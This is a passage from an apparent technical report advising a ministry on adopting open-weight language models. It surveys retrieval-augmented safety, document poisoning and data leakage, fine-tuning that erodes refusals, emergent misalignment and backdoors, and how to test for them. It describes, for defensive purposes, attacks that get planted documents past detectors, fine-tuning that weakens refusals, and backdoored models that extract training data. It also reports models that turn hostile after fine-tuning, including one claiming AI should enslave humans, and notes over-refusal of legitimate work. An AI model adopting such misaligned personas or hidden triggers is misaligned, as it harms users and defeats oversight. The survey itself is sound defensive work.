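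*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives reasons not to rely on any single percentage. The study tested 31 models on statements that put a capital in the wrong country. Larger models tended to rely more on what they had learned, and changing only the wording of the question could shift a model's reliance on memory by up to 95 percentage points. Every model followed a coherent passage of about 120 tokens more often than a bare statement, which favors retrieving whole paragraphs over single sentences.

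Retrieval may work less well for laws than for capitals, because laws change more often. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a document is least likely to alter a model's answer about facts that change over time. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but his questions were mostly about films and books, whose directors and authors don't change. The ministry should test its assistant on recently amended statutes in particular.

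A model may also answer from memory when the documents contain no answer. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, told models to use only the supplied documents and then gave them random ones, so a model that obeyed would have answered nothing correctly. Llama-3-8B answered 0.3% of the questions correctly, but Phi-3 answered 28.8% from memory. If the ministry's search missed the new rule, a model like Phi-3 could confidently tell the caseworker 14 days.

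### Refusals set off by a document

A retrieved document can also bring a sensitive subject into a harmless question. All the questions in Spörer's August 2026 test were about matters such as revenue and business segments. The eight models from Chinese providers refused 18 times in 23,736 attempts (0.08%), while the other models never refused.

Fifteen of the 18 refusals came from three DeepSeek models, which each refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai. Moutai's annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Zhipu's GLM 5 refused two questions about the American clothing company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions disruption from the Hong Kong protests. It also refused one question about a Thai company, for no apparent reason.

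These refusals probably came from filters around the models rather than from the weights. DeepSeek's service returned "Content Exists Risk", the same error that Qiu and colleagues had seen, and GLM 5's refusals came with the code that Zhipu's filter uses. The clearest evidence comes from Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which refused 20 questions through Moonshot's own service but answered all 20 when Spörer sent the identical requests through another company's service. Six of the 20 were about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive.

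The ministry's offline copy would not have such a filter, so the ministry may never see these refusals. But Spörer didn't run the models locally, and a low refusal rate doesn't rule out slanted answers. The ministry could check its own copy by asking the same routine question with and without a politically sensitive paragraph among the retrieved passages. An agency that rents a Chinese model from a hosting company should run this check on the service it will use.

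### Do documents weaken safety training?

Retrieval can make a model less safe, though an organisation might expect answers drawn from trusted documents to be safer than answers from memory. An and colleagues tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Eight of the models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, mostly for the worse. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and to 9.2% with them.

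Harmful paragraphs explain only part of this. Two AI judges found nothing harmful in 94.7% of the sets of retrieved paragraphs, but Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time with those sets. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.6% to 11.4% with safe documents, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. Retrieving more paragraphs generally made the models less safe.

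In the unsafe answers, An and colleagues found that models sometimes used harmless information for a harmful purpose. One drew on a paragraph about police tracking cars by GPS to give advice on evading the police. Others added dangerous details from their own memory, despite instructions to use only the supplied documents. The researchers suspect that safety training rarely includes summarising supplied documents, so the habit of refusing doesn't carry over to that task.

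In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated the possible causes by giving five open models the same harmful questions under four conditions. The table shows how often the models answered correctly.

| Model | No documents | A document contains the answer | Documents on the topic, without the answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
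| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

These figures measure accuracy, not harm, and some of the low scores in the first column may reflect ignorance rather than refusal. Separate AI safety judges flagged fewer answers as harmful, though Indira Saravanan and Fraser think the judges missed some, typically descriptions of historical events and nonviolent crimes. As with accuracy, the number of answers judged harmful was highest when a document contained the answer. It was lowest with random documents, partly because the models replied that they couldn't find the information. This protection is weak because it disappears as soon as the search finds the right page.

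Both studies therefore found that a model's refusals without documents are a poor guide to its behaviour with them. They disagree about harmless documents. An and colleagues found that harmless documents made most models less safe. In the newer study, harmless documents on the topic clearly raised the rate of harmful answers only in Qwen. Phi's rate rose slightly, and the other three models' rates stayed about the same or fell. The newer study found no sign that extra text is dangerous in itself, since random documents made every model safer.

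Differences between the studies could explain this. They used different models, questions and judges, and the judges in the newer study agreed only moderately. An and colleagues added paragraphs that the search had ranked as relevant, so their longer prompts also contained more about the harmful topic. Some paragraphs they classed as safe may have contained useful pieces of an answer. An adopter can't tell from either study how its own model will behave, so it has to test the model with the documents it will use.

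This effect partly helps an interior ministry. One of its complaints was that the assistant would not summarise police files on explosives, and a model that is more likely to answer when given the file may need no retraining. But the ministry then has to rely on access permissions, because the model's refusals will not stop a clerk who has access to the wrong file.

Retrieval can also undo the benefit of filtering pretraining data, because the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested could still use dangerous facts given in the prompt. If the ministry chose a filtered model and then put technical manuals on nerve agents in its document store, the filtering would do little to keep that knowledge from anyone who could search the store.

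### Planted documents and leaks

Anyone who can get a text into the store can try to influence the answers. A closed network doesn't prevent this, because an interior ministry receives letters, applications and email attachments from the public. A planted document might contain a false claim or an instruction to the model. Jeripity Venkata's results suggest that open models will often treat a fluent falsehood as true, even when told to be careful.

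Liu and colleagues sort the defences by where they act. Some screen documents before they enter the store, looking for unusual text or for vectors suspiciously close to many possible questions. Others compare the retrieved passages and isolate any that look corrupted. A third group has the model combine answers from several passages, so that one planted document cannot decide the result. Some defences in this group come with a mathematical guarantee that holds as long as the number of planted documents stays below a limit.

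None of these is reliable against a well-informed attacker. In one test that the survey cites, attackers who knew how the system worked got up to about 96% of their documents past a detector. The ministry can reduce the risk more simply by storing letters from the public separately from statutes and internal guidance, and searching the letters only when a question concerns them.

The opposite danger is that the assistant reveals too much of what it retrieves. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected document and left the rest of the answer in place. Copying of longer passages fell to zero, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B.

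Another filter in the survey blocked attempts in English to extract personal data, but 7.5% leaked when the questions were in Arabic and 17.5% when they were in Swahili. Results from an English test may therefore not apply to a ministry that works in a smaller language.

Most published defences appear to work better than this, and 108 of the 118 papers in the survey report an improvement. But researchers nearly always tested their own defences, and only 11 of the papers tested them against an attacker who could learn from earlier replies. Privacy controls also commonly make the system slower, less useful or worse at finding documents, according to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

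An output filter is therefore a poor substitute for permissions that keep a document out of the prompt. The ministry also has to protect the index. If it is unencrypted, it needs the same protection as the confidential files, because software can turn its stored vectors back into readable text. In one test, encrypting the vectors in a form that the search could still use lowered the recovered text's accuracy score from 83 to 12 out of 100.

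## What new faults can fine-tuning bring?

Retrieval can supply the current law, but the ministry may still fine-tune its model to write good case summaries. That training can make the model worse, even if every example is harmless. Kaplan and colleagues found that it can make a model less accurate about facts it previously got right. Fine-tuning can also weaken the model's refusals or store private text in the weights.

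### Harmless examples, weaker refusals

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data could undo the safety training of models such as Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024), Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell tested six small models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. They used LoRA to train each one on Dolly, a public set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, and counted hateful replies to 2,400 prompts, many of them chosen to provoke. The share of hateful replies from Google's post-trained Gemma-2B rose from 1.1% to 8.8%, which was higher than the 5.0% from the base version without Google's post-training. In Llama-2-7B, the share hardly changed.

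In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on newer models. They trained eight chat models on harmless datasets to produce 138 fine-tuned versions, and sent each version 288 harmful requests. In 84 of the 138, the share of requests the model helped with rose by at least 10 percentage points. The table shows the results for four of the models after LoRA training on 1,600 examples.

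| Model | Before | After general instructions or coding tasks | After school maths or medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |

Full fine-tuning did more damage, raising Llama's share to between 53.5% and 84.4%. The ministry's engineers should expect some loss, because its letters and summaries are more like the general instructions, which include summarising, than like maths problems.

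The type of training data alone doesn't predict how much fine-tuning will weaken a model's refusals. Cao and colleagues' Llama still refused nearly everything after training on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that after ordinary LoRA training of the same model on the same dataset, between 33% and 38% of harmful requests succeeded. Alpaca, a general instruction set, weakened refusals in every chat model Cao and colleagues trained on it. In *Safety Offset Learning*, however, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained two Llama models and a small Qwen on a cleaned copy of Alpaca and found almost no change. On one standard set of harmful requests, these models' answers scored between 1.00 and 1.13 for harmfulness, where 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit help.

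These studies used different training settings and tests, and chance also affects the results. Cao and colleagues repeated each LoRA run with three random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the examples. Results for the same model and data differed by up to 26 points. A ministry that trains its model twice on the same letters may therefore get one safe version and one unsafe one.

Published specialist models show similarly mixed results. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, scored Qwen3-8B at 5.60 and a medical version of it at 4.50, where higher is safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning made one family of models safer and several others less safe. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026),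 a medically trained Qwen3-8B made biased judgements in 13 of 40 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's demographic details, compared with 6 of 40 for the original. With only 40 pairs, that difference could be chance, but the trained model also did worse on every other safety measure in the study.

### The model still recognises a harmful request

A model that helps with a bank robbery may no longer recognise that the request is harmful, or it may recognise this and help anyway. To distinguish the two, Cao and colleagues trained probes on each original model's activations to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied the same probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They measured

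separation = (mean score on harmful requests − mean score on harmless requests) / spread of the scores

At the last token of the request, the separation stayed at 97% or more of its original value in all 138 versions, including one that helped with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, it fell to a median of 38% in the versions with weakened refusals. At that token, the gap between the two means typically shrank to 53% of its original size, while the spread grew by 30%. Together, these changes would reduce the separation to about 41% of its original value (0.53 / 1.30), close to the measured median.

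The models therefore still carried the information that a request was harmful, but it had less influence on how they began their answers. A probe can't prove that a model uses the information the probe detects. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) intervened directly in a Llama model that had lost its refusals. They replaced its final-layer activations just before the first word of the answer with those from the same model before fine-tuning. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing words over complying ones.

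Here too, fine-tuning covers a behavior without removing it, but this time the adopter wanted to keep that behavior. This suggests that the repair may take little training, because the model doesn't have to relearn what a harmful request looks like.

### Bad habits that spread

Fine-tuning on harmless examples mostly makes a model more willing to comply with bad requests, but examples that contain a bad habit can also lead it to offer bad advice unasked. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press notice about their paper, they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including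 that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect also appeared in an open model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same kind of flawed code, but with requests that said the code was for a security course. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, so what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions seems to have mattered more than the code.

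Other researchers have produced the effect with quite different material. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice took Llama-3.3-70B from no misaligned answers to 40.7%. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 such datasets and tested them on eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training. For each behaviour they calculated

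shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that deceived in 50% of answers before training and 70% afterwards would score 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. A score of 1 means the model always misbehaves.

The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B. Four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families had average shifts between 0.197 and 0.236. The two newest models barely changed on average, shifting by 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. When Domingues and colleagues trained the models on the same prompts with good answers, the shift was close to zero, so the bad answers had caused the larger shifts.

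Choosing a recent model may be enough to avoid these faults, but these results don't establish that. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and the LoRA add-ons changed the attention component in only 16 of its 64 layers, so the training may have had less effect on it than on the others. Gemma-4 scored 0.425 for deception despite its low average. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once. Ministral lost 6.7 points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect damage to the model rather than a learned tendency to cause harm.

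Their results also show that a short test can easily miss the problem. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions most researchers use, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on the longer test.

### Why would bad code lead to bad advice?

The leading explanation is that a model learns in pretraining to imitate the many kinds of character found in web text, including malicious ones, and post-training then settles it into the role of a helpful assistant. A malicious character is much more likely than a helpful assistant to insert security flaws without mentioning them, so moving the model towards that character reduces the loss when it is fine-tuned on such code. The model then takes on the character's other habits as well.

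The models' internal activations provide good evidence for this. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI models before and after such training. It found several directions in the activations that correspond to a misaligned character, including a "toxic persona" direction that controlled the effect most strongly. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar directions in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single direction made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of answers, and changing the directions could bring misaligned models nearly back to normal. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated these directions, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

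*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested the explanation by blocking a small group of such directions throughout training on bad examples. The rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 27.7% to zero. When the same directions were added to a model that had not had this training, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

Researchers disagree mainly about how robust and lasting this effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment by narrow training, but found it highly sensitive to superficial properties of the training examples, with little evidence of a stable internal signature. Either way, an adopter has reason to check its examples.

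The ministry probably won't train its assistant on malicious advice, but its old software may well contain security flaws, and a programmer might train the assistant on that software without fixing them. Training on political examples could also have side effects. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) studied how training a model to hold one narrow position can shift its wider ideology. An adopter that corrects a model's answers on Taiwan should therefore also check its answers on unrelated political questions.

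### Fixes that hide the problem

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour in a misaligned model. *An Emergent Mirage* gives a reason for caution about such quick repairs. Its first attempt also worked almost at once, but much of the effect came from a difference in answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

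In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a more serious problem when they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the examples. But when the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, a model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Some misbehaviour remained when the share of insecure code was only 5%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern.

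Training on good examples afterwards had the same weakness. Models trained on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code could pass the usual test but still misbehave when a prompt looked like a coding task. A third method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that allows the bad behaviour in that case. This removed the misbehaviour from ordinary prompts, but a similar instruction, even one with the opposite meaning, could bring it back.

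All three methods lowered the overall rate of misbehaviour, but the misbehaviour that remains appears when a prompt resembles the training examples. This is a problem for the ministry because the engineers will train the assistant on case files, and staff will then use it on case files all day. A standard set of test questions could miss a fault that appears in that work.

### Private data in the weights

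A fine-tuned model can also memorise its fine-tuning examples and repeat them to anyone allowed to use it, because its weights can't restrict who sees each one as a document store can.

The base developer may be able to extract the examples too. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, showed that a developer could prepare a model before release so that it can later extract an adopter's training data from the fine-tuned version. The tests covered four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. The method recovered up to 76.3% of the prompts word for word in realistic conditions, and up to 94.9% in ideal conditions. In the ministry's case, the prompts are the sensitive part because each one would contain a letter.

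An unprepared model also leaked, but much less. In one comparison using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the recovered share was 9.1% without the preparation and 39.6% with it. The preparation didn't lower the models' scores on general benchmarks, so ordinary testing would not reveal it. Zhang and colleagues showed that the attack is possible, but this is not evidence that any developer has carried it out.

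The developer needs to send the adopted model questions and read its answers, but it doesn't need the weights. Running the model offline prevents the developer from querying it, which is a real advantage over putting it behind a public website. The ministry would lose this protection if it later reused the model for a public chatbot, or if a copy of the weights left the ministry. An assistant that drafts replies to outsiders is still partly exposed, because a reply can carry the model's text to them, so staff should read each draft before sending it.

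Another ICLR paper, *Watch your steps*, showed that an attacker can build a model that behaves harmlessly when downloaded and misbehaves only after the adopter fine-tunes it. A clean test of the downloaded model therefore doesn't rule out faults in the fine-tuned one, so the ministry has to test both before and after fine-tuning.

### What helps, and what it costs

The easiest way to restore lost refusals is a small amount of safety training. Guo and colleagues damaged models by fine-tuning them on 100 ordinary examples, then cut successful harmful requests to zero by training them on 10 examples of refusals. After 5,000 ordinary examples, 50 refusals were enough. General ability mostly held, but one of the four repaired Llama models in their comparison lost 10.6 points on a reading test. An interior ministry should also check that the repaired assistant will still summarise police files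 on explosives, because the general benchmarks would not detect new refusals of legitimate work.

Another approach is to change the model less. The table shows Guo and colleagues' results from training Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca with each method. Before training, 6.2% of harmful requests succeeded and the model scored 68.6% on a test of general knowledge.

| Method and number of examples | Harmful requests that succeeded | General knowledge |
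|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 100 | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| LoRA, 100 | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, 5,000 | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 5,000 | 44.8% | 65.3% |

The full fine-tuning was so harsh that the model scored 28% on the knowledge test, barely better than guessing among four answers, and an engineer would notice that something had gone wrong. LoRA protected both knowledge and refusals, though it protected refusals much less well with 5,000 examples, about as many as the ministry might use. It also left nearly every planted backdoor working in Luong and Chen's tests, so a ministry that uses LoRA to preserve the model's safety training should expect more of the base developer's other training to survive too.

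*RefusalGuard* restricts the training itself so that it disturbs refusals less, at the price of slightly lower accuracy on the new task. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, instead repair the finished model with a weight edit. They calculate the refusal direction r in the original model and strengthen it in the fine-tuned one:

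W′ = W + α · rrᵀW̃

Here α sets the strength, and W̃ keeps only the part of W that is most active on harmful requests, so that responses to ordinary requests change little. The method is roughly the reverse of the edit that removes refusals. It requires the original model, which the adopter has already downloaded, but no further training. In a preliminary test on a medical version of Llama 2, a simpler form of the method that used all of W cut the success rate of one automated attack from 31% to 4%. However, that model had already refused all the plain harmful requests before the edit, and it did slightly worse against one of the other attacks afterwards. The method hasn't been tried on models as recent as the ministry's. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that a defence designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely works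 against attacks from another, so restored refusals don't show that a backdoor has gone.

Zhang and colleagues tried to protect private data with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what the model can learn from any single example. This reduced the leak but often made the model much less useful. Training for longer could make the leak worse. They found that the models memorised the prompts because some popular training software counts errors in the prompts as well as in the answers. Counting only errors in the answers should therefore help, though answers can also contain private data, such as a name and address in a summary.

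Removing personal details before training is safer, because the model can't memorise a name that isn't in its training data. This conclusion rests on logic rather than experiments, and it depends on how thoroughly the ministry removes the details. Software that replaces names and addresses with placeholders will miss some, so staff have to check the results. Even without a name, a rare illness in a small village may identify someone. Doing this for a few thousand letters could take weeks, and inventing letters that teach the same style might take less work.

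## How can an adopter test whether a model is clean?

Even after careful preparation, the ministry's engineers can't assume that the finished model is sound. The obvious check is to send it many prompts and count the bad answers. This is a good way to find common faults, but it often misses secret triggers.

### What a thousand good answers prove

If a model fails on a share p of all prompts, the chance that it passes n randomly chosen prompts in a row is

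(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that fails on 0.3% of prompts has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 test prompts without a failure. A model that fails more often is even less likely to do so, and 1,000 good answers therefore put the failure rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts, so lowering it to 0.03% takes 10,000 prompts without a failure. If staff send 5,000 prompts a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would still mean about 15 bad answers a day.

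The calculation assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only 80% of them, the limit rises to 0.3% / 0.8, or nearly 0.4%. The limit also applies only to prompts like those tested. Testing a model on a thousand English questions about residence permits gives almost no evidence of how it answers questions in Chinese, and even less of how it responds to a secret phrase.

If a trigger is three tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ possible phrases. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 32 years. The trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle with three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3 and gave contestants the full weights. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a blog post by one contestant, lists random prompting among the approaches that didn't work.

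Real backdoors can be easier to set off than this arithmetic implies, because part of the trigger is sometimes enough. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues planted a five-token trigger in several models and tried random subsets of it. In the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. An engineer could find such a backdoor by trying each token in the vocabulary once.

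Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe a search of this kind in a post on the forum LessWrong. Their backdoors made models comply with harmful requests. To such requests they added about 12,000 random tokens and a list of candidates that included the planted trigger. The trigger usually ranked near the top, but many ordinary tokens also overcame the models' refusals. In one Qwen model, the trigger ranked near the middle. The search showed that something was wrong with these models but did not reliably identify the problem.

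### A test set for the ministry

Random sampling is still the right way to measure ordinary faults, and it is much more informative with a well-designed test set. The most useful design pairs prompts that differ in one feature, such as the petitions that Liu and colleagues set in different cities, or the same coding task requested once for the ministry and once for an unnamed client.

Only the pairs with different results matter in such a test. Suppose that, out of 500 pairs, 20 produce insecure code only when the prompt names the ministry and 5 only when it doesn't. If the name made no difference, each of those 25 pairs would be equally likely to show insecure code with the name or without it. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time, so the engineers should take the result seriously.

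The prompts should come from the ministry's real work and include retrieved documents, since both can reveal faults that short questions do not. The engineers should also use the exact instructions that the software places before each conversation. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes a backdoor with two triggers, one in such instructions and one in the user's message. It activates only when both are present, so a test with the wrong instructions could not set it off.

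The set needs versions in every language staff use, because R1's censorship varied so much between languages. It also needs requests the assistant should fulfil, such as summarising a police file on explosives. Otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score.

Engineers can run the original and adapted models side by side on the same prompts. If both give a bad answer, the adapted model probably inherited the fault, and if only the adapted model does, the adaptation probably caused it. Models choose tokens partly at random, so each prompt needs several runs. Some of the prompts should be new to the people who wrote the training examples, or the test may measure only how well the model learned those examples.

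An automated judge can score thousands of answers, but people should check a random sample that includes answers it passed, because reading only the flagged ones won't reveal the faults it missed. Suppose the judge flags 50 of 1,000 answers, all correctly, and staff find faults in 4 of 200 answers that it passed. That 2% rate suggests that about 19 of the 950 passed answers are faulty, which would bring the total to about 69.

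### When to repeat the tests

A test result for an offline model stays valid until somebody changes the system. Engineers should repeat the tests after any change, because even a small one can bring old faults back. Storing the weights at lower precision restored the refusals in one version of R1 1776, and ordinary fine-tuning restored refusals that an edit had suppressed.

The ministry should therefore retest the model after every training run, weight edit or compression, and after changes to the document store. Chang, Shah and colleagues note in *Models don't have passports* (2026) that new system instructions or a different host can also change a model's behaviour, even if the weights stay the same.

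The ministry could run a short fixed set of tests every night and the full set only when it adds a new kind of document or changes the search software, because running the full set every time a clerk files a letter would be impractical. If the ministry has used unlearning, the full set should include the relearning test.

### Checking where a model came from

Before any of these tests, the engineers should check the downloaded file for ordinary malware, which may run as soon as someone loads the model. Standard malware scanners look for this but cannot detect hidden behaviour in the weights, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes from such malware. A matching checksum cannot rule out either risk, because a malicious file can come with its own correct checksum, as Tanveer points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026).

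Neither check tests a seller's account of how it made a model. A company might claim to have trained a model from scratch when it had fine-tuned someone else's. In April 2026, Cisco, the American network equipment company, released the Model Provenance Kit, a free program that compares two models to determine whether one derives from the other or both share an ancestor.

The program first compares the models' architecture descriptions. If these are inconclusive, it compares the weights in five ways. One uses the distances between token vectors, a pattern that differs between training runs and survives fine-tuning. Another measures the correlation between the weights themselves, which should be almost zero for independently trained models. The program combines the results into a score from 0 to 1 and treats 0.70 or more as a sign of common origin. It ignores tokenizer similarity because unrelated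 developers often use the same tokenizer.

Cisco tested the program on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, and it classified 107 of the 111 correctly, or 96.4%. It recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or compressed copy. All four errors involved extreme changes, in which the developer had either distilled a 12-layer model into one with 4 layers of half the width or rebuilt the vocabulary for a specialist field. A seller could make changes like these to hide a model's origin, though at some cost. The program needs the weights of both models, and a match does not show whether either contains a backdoor.

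In August 2026, Cisco and another company, VAIL, used such comparisons to study NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Cisco's method compares weights, while VAIL's compares the models' responses to fixed inputs. NVIDIA is American, but according to its documentation, some of these models started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen. For each Nemotron model, Chang and colleagues found the most similar models in a large catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models.

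| Starting point of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of similar models, by weights | Qwen share, by responses |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Meta's Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

The Qwen ancestry was still detectable after NVIDIA's further training. A rule against models from Chinese publishers would allow these NVIDIA models, although they started from Chinese weights, but would exclude an offline copy of Qwen that Alibaba cannot reach.

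These averages, however, are a poor guide to any single model. By VAIL's method, the Qwen share for individual models with Qwen ancestry ranged from 0% to 54%. Similar responses can also come from shared training data. Chang and colleagues therefore treat similarity as a reason to investigate a model's history, and rely on documents or a check of the original weights to establish that history. An adopter that has to avoid Chinese weights should ask the publisher for the model's history in writing. It would still have to test whether any unwanted behaviour came with the weights.

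### Comparing activations

Some newer tests look for hidden behaviour inside the model. Researchers in Bonn published one of these, activation-matched fine-tuning, in September 2026. It identified Chinese politics in Qwen2.5 but not in Llama 2, and it can also look for behaviour that nobody has thought of.

The engineers start with a second model that they trust, called the anchor. They train it on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts to copy the suspect model's activations. The anchor learns how the suspect handles ordinary text, but it gets no practice on the rare inputs that set off a hidden behaviour. Afterwards, both models read new prompts, and the software adds up how far their activations differ:

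mismatch = sum over all layers of (1 − cosine similarity)

The cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction, so a perfect copy has a mismatch of zero. To see which subjects stand out, the software calculates

z = (average for the subject − average for harmless prompts) / spread for harmless prompts

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports tests on 518 groups of ten prompts. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with a backdoor that made it quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter had a z-score of 6.06 and obsessive messages about other stories had 2.74, while about 5% of groups exceeded 1.645. Neither group met the condition for the backdoor, but an engineer reading the highest-scoring groups would have had two good clues.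 The test was somewhat generous because the researchers deliberately included a few subjects close to the triggers.

Politically sensitive Chinese subjects had a z-score of 5.01 in Qwen2.5 but only 0.85 in an older DeepSeek model, where the signal was too weak to stand out. This kind of comparison cannot show whether a developer intended the behaviour, and a low score is poor evidence that a model is uncensored.

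The method needs the suspect model's weights, a clean anchor and enough computing power for a short training run. The anchor is a problem for the ministry because, if it used the base version of the same model, a backdoor planted in pretraining would probably be in both and might not show up. The method also relies on finding subjects related to the trigger, and a trigger that is a random string of characters has none. All the models tested had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open models.

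### Reading the change in the weights

An adopter that trusts its starting model but not the contractor who fine-tunes it can compare the weights before and after fine-tuning. Bulut (2026) studied this case in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, using Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model. He planted a backdoor so that when the prompt mentioned a certain project, the model wrote code that contacted a different web address.

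His script subtracts the old weights from the new, calculates which tokens the difference favours, and writes the results on one page of 80 rows. Every address in the sample tasks ended in "test". In a backdoored model, one row showed that the difference favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". None of 22 clean fine-tuned models had this pattern. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then read the page, along with a description of what the contractor was supposed to change, and judged whether the model did anything else that affected security.

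Bulut also tried a simpler method that runs both models on six ordinary tasks, without the trigger, and lists the tokens that became more likely. GPT-6 Astra read those lists the same way, and the table shows how many models it flagged.

| Models | From the weights | From running both models |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored by full fine-tuning | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Backdoored by LoRA | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
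| Clean, full fine-tuning | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Clean, LoRA | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

Running the models worked because the backdoor had made the wrong address slightly more likely even without the trigger. For full fine-tuning, the difference between the methods could be chance. Seven backdoored models were caught only by running them and one only from the weights. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The difference is clear for LoRA, because the add-ons did not change the part of the model that half the page depends on, so that half was empty.

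GPT-6 Astra's verdicts depended on the evidence. It flagged none of the 47 backdoored models when Bulut deleted the rows that showed the wrong address, and only one when the description allowed the new address.

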